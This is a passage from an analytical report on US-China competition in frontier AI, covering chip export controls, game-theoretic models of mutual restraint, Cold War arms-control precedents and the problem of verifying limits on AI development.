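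Washington's decision to relax its restrictions on H200 chips partly tested whether chip denial was the main reason for China's push towards self-sufficiency. If it was, offering better chips should have weakened that push, but Beijing responded by making companies ask permission to buy them. Either China had wanted its own industry all along, in which case denial is less harmful than critics think, or earlier denial had already persuaded it that American supply was unreliable, in which case the harm is hard to undo. The episode doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the hope that selling more chips would quickly ease tensions.

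The February 2027 deadline offers a better test of how long denial can delay a rival. Some Chinese laboratories rent most of their computing power abroad, while others train mainly at home. If the rule works, the first group should fall behind the second within a year, releasing smaller models at longer intervals. SemiAnalysis expects laboratories to move training to China and serve customers from abroad. If they do this quickly, the rule will have delayed them little.

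Evidence of provocation would come from the Chinese state rather than the companies. It would include a central programme for superintelligence, orders to pool the companies' chips, or a sudden end to open-weight releases on security grounds. Spending more on chip factories would be weaker evidence, because China was already doing that. The strongest evidence would be a change soon after the November rule with no technical breakthrough to explain it.

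Even if the result were clear, the value of the restrictions would depend on how the United States used the extra months. By Gan's figures, a leader that uses the added time for a longer pause can cut the global risk from 29 to 18 percent, while one that keeps racing gains much less and still provokes its rival. So far, the United States has combined the restrictions with full-speed AI development at home.

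## Restraint that rivals return without a treaty

Racing at home while restricting China abroad gives Beijing little reason to slow down. A state can instead hold back a little, make sure its rival can see this, and wait for the rival to hold back too. Neither side has to sign anything, and either can speed up again if the other cheats. This can work only if both would rather be careful together than race together, and if each believes the other shares this preference.

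### The security dilemma

In the classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that states that only want to be safe can still threaten each other, because many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a state often has no such harmless way to protect itself. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut Germany off from its colonies. British ministers saw the German fleet as a threat and often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

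Jervis argued that the security dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Frontier AI does not clearly meet either condition. The same model can find software flaws for defenders or attackers, and it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is for. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which is ahead.

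Jervis explains the role of trust with the stag hunt, the game that Babic and Wong prefer to the race. A hunter can settle for a rabbit without thinking the others are greedy. The hunter might worry that they misunderstand the plan or distrust somebody else in the group. Voicing that suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to defect first.

The RAND game with c = 3, where the dividing line was 47 percent, works the same way. Both governments are cautious if each puts the chance that the other will accelerate at 40 percent, but both race if each puts it at 55 percent, even though the technology, the danger and the prize are the same. Roussel and colleagues call the matching part of their model "Trust".

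Much therefore depends on where governments get their estimates. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from American sources. They note that technology companies do much of the lobbying, and that groups with inside knowledge and something to gain from competition have exaggerated foreign threats before. This account fits the evidence about the Chinese state better than the evidence about Chinese companies.

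Governments can also leave cooperation out of their calculations. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned that neither might build. Arguments for racing to superintelligence often leave out the same possibility, that no country builds it.

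Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let a troublemaker on the Continent show its intentions before responding, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then. On this reasoning, the United States can take a first step more easily than China can, because it could lose some of its lead of several months without falling behind.

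That lead is useful only if Washington would notice a Chinese sprint in time to respond. Jervis also stresses that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel. An official who believes that the first superintelligence will rule the world forever won't feel safe with a six-month lead, and perhaps not even with a three-year one. A state that is safe because it is far stronger than its rivals frightens them, which makes them less likely to return its restraint. Jervis's ideal is a state that can absorb a betrayal but would still suffer badly if cooperation collapsed.

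### Small steps that invite a reply

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to change a rival's expectations without a treaty. One side announces a limited concession in advance, carries it out on schedule, and invites the other side to respond in a way it chooses. Each step should be small enough that the first side can still defend itself, and clear enough for the rival to check. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side answers firmly, but only enough to restore the balance.

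Osgood wanted the first side to keep making concessions for a while even if the other side did not respond, because a suspicious government will take a single concession for a trick. Under simple tit for tat, by contrast, each side copies the other's last move, so two states that start badly can punish each other indefinitely.

President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and praised the Soviet people's sacrifices in the Second World War. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev said that he would stop producing strategic bombers. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment", but with no control group, it is hard to tell whether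 Kennedy's gestures caused the Soviet ones. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had already given both leaders a strong reason to ease the confrontation, and they gave up little in their early concessions.

A comparable step in AI would have to be visible to the Chinese government, give up only a small part of the American lead, and concern something that the Chinese government fears. Anthropic's six-week training delay was small, but the company disclosed it only after it had begun and can't make promises for the American government.

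*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a country can try to keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, which would help limit what it gives up by taking such steps. The United States could, for example, limit the use of AI to automate AI research while American companies kept competing in chips, robots and consumer products. But foreign governments have the most difficulty observing what happens inside a laboratory. Chip exports are much easier to observe, but allowing more of them gives the rival computing power it can use to race.

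Chinese officials would also want to know how long a concession would last. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and the US government has reversed its chip policy several times under the same president. A long series of small steps that continued after political attitudes in Washington changed would be better evidence of US intentions than one large concession.

### A model of two developers who slow down together

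Osgood's argument was psychological. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two developers who care only about their own profits would ever keep to a safe pace without an agreement. Their model is about firms, though they say in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety, which covers both alignment research and society's readiness, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the current level of safety. Above that level, both firms face a constant or rising risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

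When a firm advances its capability at full speed, its own profit grows at rate α and its rival's shrinks at a lower rate, β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both advance only as fast as safety does, at a fraction g of full speed, each firm's profit grows at only g(α − β), but without any danger.

Suppose the chance of disaster is the same, λ a year, whenever the leading capability is above the threshold. The firms start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If they discount future profits at rate r, the two possible futures are worth the following to each firm, per unit of current profit:

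- Both pace forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Both race forever: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If a firm that chooses safety moves at half the speed of a racing firm (g = 0.5) and joint racing raises profits by 4 percent a year, racing adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or two percentage points of growth a year. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing everything is below 2 percent.

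This calculation compares only what the firms get if both pace with what they get if both race. It doesn't show that pacing is an equilibrium, because either firm might still gain by speeding up alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

In the basic model, each firm sees changes in the other's capability immediately. A firm that speeds up can't build a lead, because its rival immediately does the same, and both end up with the payoff from joint racing. A firm therefore gains nothing by breaking away when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same threshold, 2 percent in the example, but only because the rival responds instantly.

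Racing remains an equilibrium past that line. A firm that is slightly ahead and on the safety threshold may face a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the safe pace for a while, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up but gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profit, so it gains by slowing only when λ is greater than (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, this second line is at 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 percent.

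| Yearly chance of disaster above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Only racing | Either firm does better by racing than it would under joint pacing |
| 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing | Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other |
| Above 5% | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will |

When the danger grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. The two lines stay in the same place. The plan of racing in every situation, including when one firm is ahead, fails in the top region.

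The middle region is another coordination game, and its size depends on g and β. If safety research speeds up so that g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lines fall to 1 and 2.5 percent, because the safe pace now sacrifices less growth. If the firms compete more fiercely and β rises from 0.06 to 0.09, the lower line falls to 0.5 percent while the upper one stays at 5. Fierce rivals gain little from advancing together, so even a small danger makes joint pacing worthwhile for them. But whether they pace now depends on trust in each other over a much wider range of danger, between 0.5 and 5 percent.

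Pacing may never begin if safety is already far behind. With λ at 3 percent and r at 10 percent, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms above the threshold would pause only if safety could catch up within about 2.6 years. If it needed longer, both would keep racing, because during a pause their existing systems would remain dangerous while their profits stopped growing. The model doesn't let firms switch those systems off. A government that could order a shutdown would have a better option, but one that thinks alignment is decades away might see little point in waiting.

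### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Laboratories build models months before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's new capability only after a fixed lag, L. A firm can then race for that long without provoking a response and gain a lead of L(1 − g). It keeps the lead and the extra profit even after the rival finds out and starts to race too.

In the middle region, pacing then lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the example's numbers and a 3 percent chance of disaster, the lag can be at most about 4.8 years. At 2.1 percent, just above the threshold where pacing becomes possible, the limit is five months.

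These limits are long because everything in the example happens slowly. If all the yearly rates, including the discount rate, were ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, or about six months for the longer one and two weeks for the shorter. If AI progress were fast and the case for pacing only just held, a foreign intelligence agency would have to detect a sprint within weeks.

Above the upper line, pacing can survive any lag, since the danger alone can deter a firm from going ahead. But joint racing is also possible with any lag, so even a very high risk doesn't guarantee that firms that can't see each other will slow down. The model probably understates the problem of secrecy, because in it an unreleased AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody. In practice, a laboratory can use an unreleased system to speed up its research, and the system can do harm before its release,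 as in the Medicare breach.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the research group METR, could shorten the lag. The United States and China have no evaluator that both would let into their labs, which is one reason advocates of joint restraint usually end up discussing formal inspection.

Trust has a model of its own in an earlier paper. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, again consider two firms that share a danger, but here stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If risk is high enough for each firm to want to stop when its rival does, the result depends on how strong this suspicion is:

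- With low trust, both firms race until disaster strikes.
- With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection doesn't always help. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. When trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring can make waiting so attractive that neither firm goes first, and only very fast detection makes an immediate stop stable again. A permanent stop is therefore a risky opening move. If nobody follows, a state loses less from a pause that it can end, which is a point in favour of Osgood's small steps.

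The leaders of two American companies say they are in this position. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer this too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Governments differ from the firms in these models in ways that mostly make pacing harder. The models include no prize for lasting dominance, only profits that change gradually with capabilities. The firms also know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous crossing it is, but governments may disagree about both. In the RAND game, one government with a low estimate of the danger was enough to start a race.

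### Three times a state went first

Several times during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave something up before they had a treaty, or without ever having one.

| Case | What states gave up | What their rivals could observe | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Nuclear test explosions | Most explosions, but not preparations for new ones | The Soviet Union stopped for almost three years, then resumed with a large series |
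| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | The whole offensive programme | Closed plants and destroyed stocks, but not whether secret work continued | The Soviet Union signed a ban and expanded its programme in secret |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Thousands of short-range weapons | Public announcements and some of the withdrawals | The Soviet Union announced similar cuts within nine days |

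The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after completing a series. The United States and Britain kept testing until the end of October. The Soviet Union had started again by then, and it carried out its last two tests before the pause in early November. None of the three then tested a weapon for 34 months, although no treaty required them to stop. Large explosions are hard to hide, and each side knew that if it resumed testing, the others would too.

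The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of nuclear tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. It had prepared them during treaty talks, and the United States needed months to organise a full series of its own. Kennedy said the next year that he would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium". American scientists had secretly carried out dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields during the moratorium. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960.

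The case is encouraging for AI because rivals who deeply distrusted each other held back for almost three years. But a training run produces no explosion for others to detect. During a pause, a laboratory can also keep buying chips, collecting data and improving its algorithms, which makes a sudden restart even more valuable than it was for bomb designers. A joint pause in AI would therefore need a way to observe these preparations as well as the training itself.

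In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable and saw little need for them when the country had nuclear ones. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Soviet government soon set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after one of its directors defected in 1989.

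Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The restraint was real, but it failed to reassure the people who most needed to see it, because closing some laboratories could not prove that others didn't exist.

This case most resembles hidden AI research, since civilian and military work look alike in both. Frontier training is at least easier to find than a fermenter, because it needs enormous data centres. The consequences of being deceived would also be very different. Nixon gave up weapons that his military hardly wanted, so Soviet cheating did not put the United States at the Soviet Union's mercy. Few people in Washington would think the country equally safe if it gave up superintelligence while China built it.

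The withdrawals of 1991 are the best example of what Osgood had in mind. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. On 5 October Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin extended these commitments in 1992. Neither side could inspect the other's warheads, and American officials later complained that they couldn't confirm whether Russia had kept all its promises.

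Both governments had their own reasons to act quickly. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the weapons had lost much of their purpose. A failed coup in Moscow that August had also raised fears that warheads would fall into the wrong hands. Bush's offer let both leaders do what they already wanted to do, which is easier than changing a rival's mind.

The 1991 case is most relevant to AI capabilities that neither government wants to see spread. Both might withhold the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, for example, because releasing them would endanger their own citizens. The case is much less relevant to general AI capability, which both governments regard as a source of future wealth and power.

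### Experiments and policy games

Researchers can put people in a position similar to that of racing governments, since they can't run controlled experiments on the governments themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play two rival technology companies. They analysed 338 participants in 172 pairs.

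In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner received a bonus worth £2. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything earned in the race, and this was more likely the larger their share of unsafe choices. The maximum probability of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

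Players chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time from the second round on. The figure was 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

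The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were a little more than twice as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and a different regression in the same paper gives a smaller effect that just misses statistical significance. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that players who are behind take more risks, is weaker still. That effect was clear only in some versions of the analysis, and only after a round in which both players had chosen safely.

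The experiment suggests that people respond to recklessness by being reckless themselves, even when they have little money at stake and cannot talk to each other. It can't show how a government would weigh a danger to its whole population. In the game, only a winner could suffer a setback, and a careful player never suffered for a rival's risks, whereas an AI catastrophe might harm everyone. Heads of government also have advisers, spies and months to think, though they must answer to voters and generals.

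Policy games are more realistic but much harder to measure. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are developing increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An independent interviewer asked the three senior facilitators about the patterns they noticed.

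The facilitators reported that good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and that players found this hard. Companies told governments that safety came first but often neglected it internally. Even after agreeing to slow down, players struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

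These are the recollections of three people who ran the games. The games' aims, according to the paper, included exploring possible futures and making players aware of catastrophic risk. The rules may have encouraged the behaviour that the facilitators noticed, and nobody played a version with different rules for comparison. Policy games are better at revealing moves that planners have overlooked than at showing how likely those moves are. For example, the facilitators came to think that a successful agreement had to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments. A Chinese leadership that expected American superintelligence to end its rule would have no reason to return American restraint.

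Officials may also ask AI systems for advice in such a crisis. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 invented dilemmas, including arms races between states. In 39 percent of cases, the models failed to choose the action that was best for everyone. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. Even in stag hunts, the average cooperation rate was only 57 percent. These results don't show how presidents behave, but two governments that relied on different models could receive opposite advice about whether to trust each other.

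## Negotiated limits and how compliance could be checked

When rivals show restraint without a treaty, neither has a right to inspect the other's laboratories. A treaty can create that right, but rivals will sign one only if each expects to do better with it than without it. Someone must then detect any cheating early enough for the other side to respond. American officials applied much the same standard to nuclear weapons. A 1989 assessment for the START treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

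### Terms that enforce themselves

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett attributes its success to terms that made countries want to join and stay. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or buy products containing CFCs from them. The more countries joined, the more trade a country lost by staying out, so joining became a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depended on what the others did. To protect the earliest members, the treaty took effect only when countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Richer members also paid poorer members' extra costs of complying. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

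The United States had an unusually easy decision about joining the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion. Cutting CFCs without other countries would have cost the same and still brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. Companies were also close to having substitutes for CFCs, whereas a government that expects superintelligence to bring dominance sees no substitute for it.

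The trade clause would be easier to apply to AI. Members could agree to sell advanced chips, and the machines that make them, only to other members. That restriction would put heavy pressure on a small country that wanted to host a laboratory trying to avoid the rules. It would put less pressure on China, which is already building its own chip industry, and almost none on the United States.

The ozone treaty also had a serious case of cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, though countries had declared almost no production. A year later, another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. The treaty survived years of undetected cheating because the ozone layer changes slowly, but a state that took years to discover a rival's secret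 AI project might already have fallen behind.

### When inspection is itself a threat

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring of arms agreements must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and that often no level of monitoring does both. They find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. In Iraq, American intelligence used the weapons inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, so he had reason to fear that openness would help his enemies overthrow him.

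This problem is acute for AI. An inspector who reads the code for a training run may learn the method that makes it work, whereas counting missiles doesn't teach anyone how to build one. A declared list of data centres would also help anyone planning the sabotage that some strategists recommend as a deterrent. The United States probably has more research secrets to lose, while China may worry more about exposing its sites to a stronger military.

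A feature meant to verify a chip's location can look like a spying device to the country that buys it. For example, in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location.

### An agreement as a game

Gan includes most of these requirements in a game between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They plan to pause capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. At each review date, each country decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret.

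In the example, surviving is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control of the future is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one of them gets away with cheating. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

| What happens | Calculation | Value to one country |
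|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, but monitoring makes cheating a gamble. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If they don't, the country that cheats gets 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the other country would get only 0.6 by continuing to wait. At a 32 percent chance of discovery, cheating has an expected value of 2.5, the same as complying, so any higher chance deters it.

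Monitoring has to reach that level at a price both countries will accept. Gan measures its strength by m, the average number of times a month that it would uncover an active secret programme. The response window, w, is how many months a country has to detect and answer a secret advance. The chance that cheating goes unnoticed throughout the window is e^(−mw), and deterrence therefore requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

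Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 − 1.0), so it won't accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, so an agreement is possible.

Deterrence at this level may not reassure a defence minister, because a rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. By the same formulas, giving inspectors a 50 percent chance of catching it would reduce each country's payoff by 1.56 at the outset, slightly more than it gains from the agreement. Cooperation therefore depends on each government trusting that the other has made the same calculation and cares about the result. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so signing a workable agreement doesn't guarantee that either country will keep to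 it.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the pause, the visible gap between the two countries doesn't change, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, which shortens the response window and means more monitoring is needed.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
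|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.00 to each country, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but neither country would want to pay for them.

The date moves a long way when the assumptions change.

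| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's early progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
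| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race | 2.9 |

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last almost as long as it needs to. After month 31.8, a cheater could not catch up before the pause ended on schedule. Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without changing the rewards of cheating.

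Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower that has the leader's computing power and copies nothing closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with such a follower possible, at least at the start. If the two countries are equal in both computing power and capability, no agreement is possible when a six-month lead would be decisive, but they can cooperate until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months.

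By this reasoning, an agreement is easier to reach while China still depends heavily on American research. Restrictions that slow China would also lengthen the response window, but only if they didn't convince Beijing that Washington was bargaining in bad faith.

These dates depend on the payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the main ones. The example is also a favourable case. If governments believe the underlying scenario's risks, which give a race an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach by racing. Its threat to race therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the first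 day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts about three days.

In the example, being overtaken, even temporarily, also counts as a strategic defeat. If all that matters is finishing first, the follower's secret advance wouldn't succeed, because the leader could wait out the full 36 months and still finish first. The agreement would then be much more stable than it appears in the table.

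### How much a joint pause lowers the risk

In Gan's simulation of the takeoff, a 12-month joint pause is barely safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone, but a joint pause can continue without the leader losing its lead. A 24-month joint pause lowers the global risk to 7 percent, compared with 29 percent for the leader's pause alone, and a 36-month joint pause lowers it to 2.3 percent.

But these figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish makes everyone safe. If the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a risk of 79 percent. The follower comes out of the pause with less safety knowledge, then goes through the whole dangerous stage at full speed. A treaty that doesn't cover what happens after the restart might achieve little.

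Sharing safety research lowers risk most when AI develops slowly. If takeoff at full speed would last 36 months instead of 18, a 36-month joint pause leaves a risk of 10.3 percent, of which 8.9 percentage points come from the follower. When the follower matches the leader's safety research, the total falls to 1.5 percent. For the 18-month takeoff, the same change lowers the risk only from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger.

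### What inspectors could observe

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying limits on AI. Most of the measures concern chips that inspectors already know about. The proposals focus less on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers the harder problem of checking what researchers do. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

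| Measure | What it can show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Where declared chips are and whether they are running | Inspectors, cameras and power meters exist | Sites that nobody declared |
| Chip counts | Where new chips go after they leave the factory | Technically feasible now, because few companies make them | Chips already in circulation |
| Audits of training | Whether a declared training run matches its records | Partly experimental | Trade secrets, and chips without suitable security features |
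| Limits on research | What known laboratories and researchers are working on | Some legal precedents, but several tools aren't ready | Small experiments that need few chips |

A complete halt at a declared data centre is the easiest commitment to verify, because inspectors can cut the power to the whole site and confirm that it stays off. A rule that allows the chips to be used for serving customers but not for training a stronger model is much harder to verify. The United States already has a precedent for permanent inspection, as its nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. However, those inspectors work under domestic law, which is very different from admitting a Chinese inspector to a Texas data centre.

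Undeclared sites are the larger problem. Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities with about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owns them. It looked only for large sites, and governments with spies and better satellites could find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before the other tasks do, because better methods will let developers reach dangerous capabilities with fewer chips.

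Counting chips can limit what a hidden project could achieve, but Gan's game leaves this out. In the game, a cheat can use all of its research computing. If most of its chips are under inspection, it can use only its hidden ones unless it openly seizes the rest, which would alert its rival. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from the leader catches up in 4.4 months with all its chips. Gan's formula implies that it would need about 11 months with a tenth of them and almost 24 with a hundredth. With that delay, an agreement that couldn't start in the original game would become possible. If counting also stopped the hidden stock from growing, the response window would stop shrinking.

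The counting has to start early because inspectors must later find every chip sold before it starts. If computing power doubles every six months, counting that began a year before a pause would cover three quarters of the computing power that existed when the pause began.

An auditor could repeat part of a declared training run and compare the results. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs and security features inside chips that could confirm what a developer ran without revealing the details. These methods might ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is still an open question whether external measurements could serve the same purpose for chips that lack such features.

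Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including interviews, search warrants, resident auditors and AI systems that review a laboratory's code. Small projects are the biggest problem for all of them. Developers needed fewer than eight top-end chips for about half of the new methods behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and nobody could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a larger and more visible site.

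The people with the skills to advance frontier AI are easier to identify. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of them, and some might report a secret project if they could do so safely. A US programme for financial whistleblowers has paid more than $2 billion in rewards since 2010. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors, though that took well over a decade. Inspection rights may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

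AI could weaken this source of information, because a project in which AI systems do most of the research has few employees who might talk. But fewer people would object to close monitoring of AI systems than of scientists. Inspectors could also use an AI to review a laboratory's code and report whether the laboratory had broken the rules, without seeing the code themselves, provided they could be sure that the AI had reviewed everything and that nobody had tampered with it.

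No two rival states have tried any of this on frontier AI. A one-in-three chance of discovery within a year seems attainable for large data centres, and in Gan's example that is enough at the start. Achieving that chance for small-scale research looks doubtful. Koopmanschap and Barten also assess only technical feasibility, not whether any government would accept the intrusion.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

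The Chinese and American governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to any limit on development. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 without announcing a result. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they discussed it again in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, and that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under that arrangement.

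Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same measures and added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", a term Xinhua did not use. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

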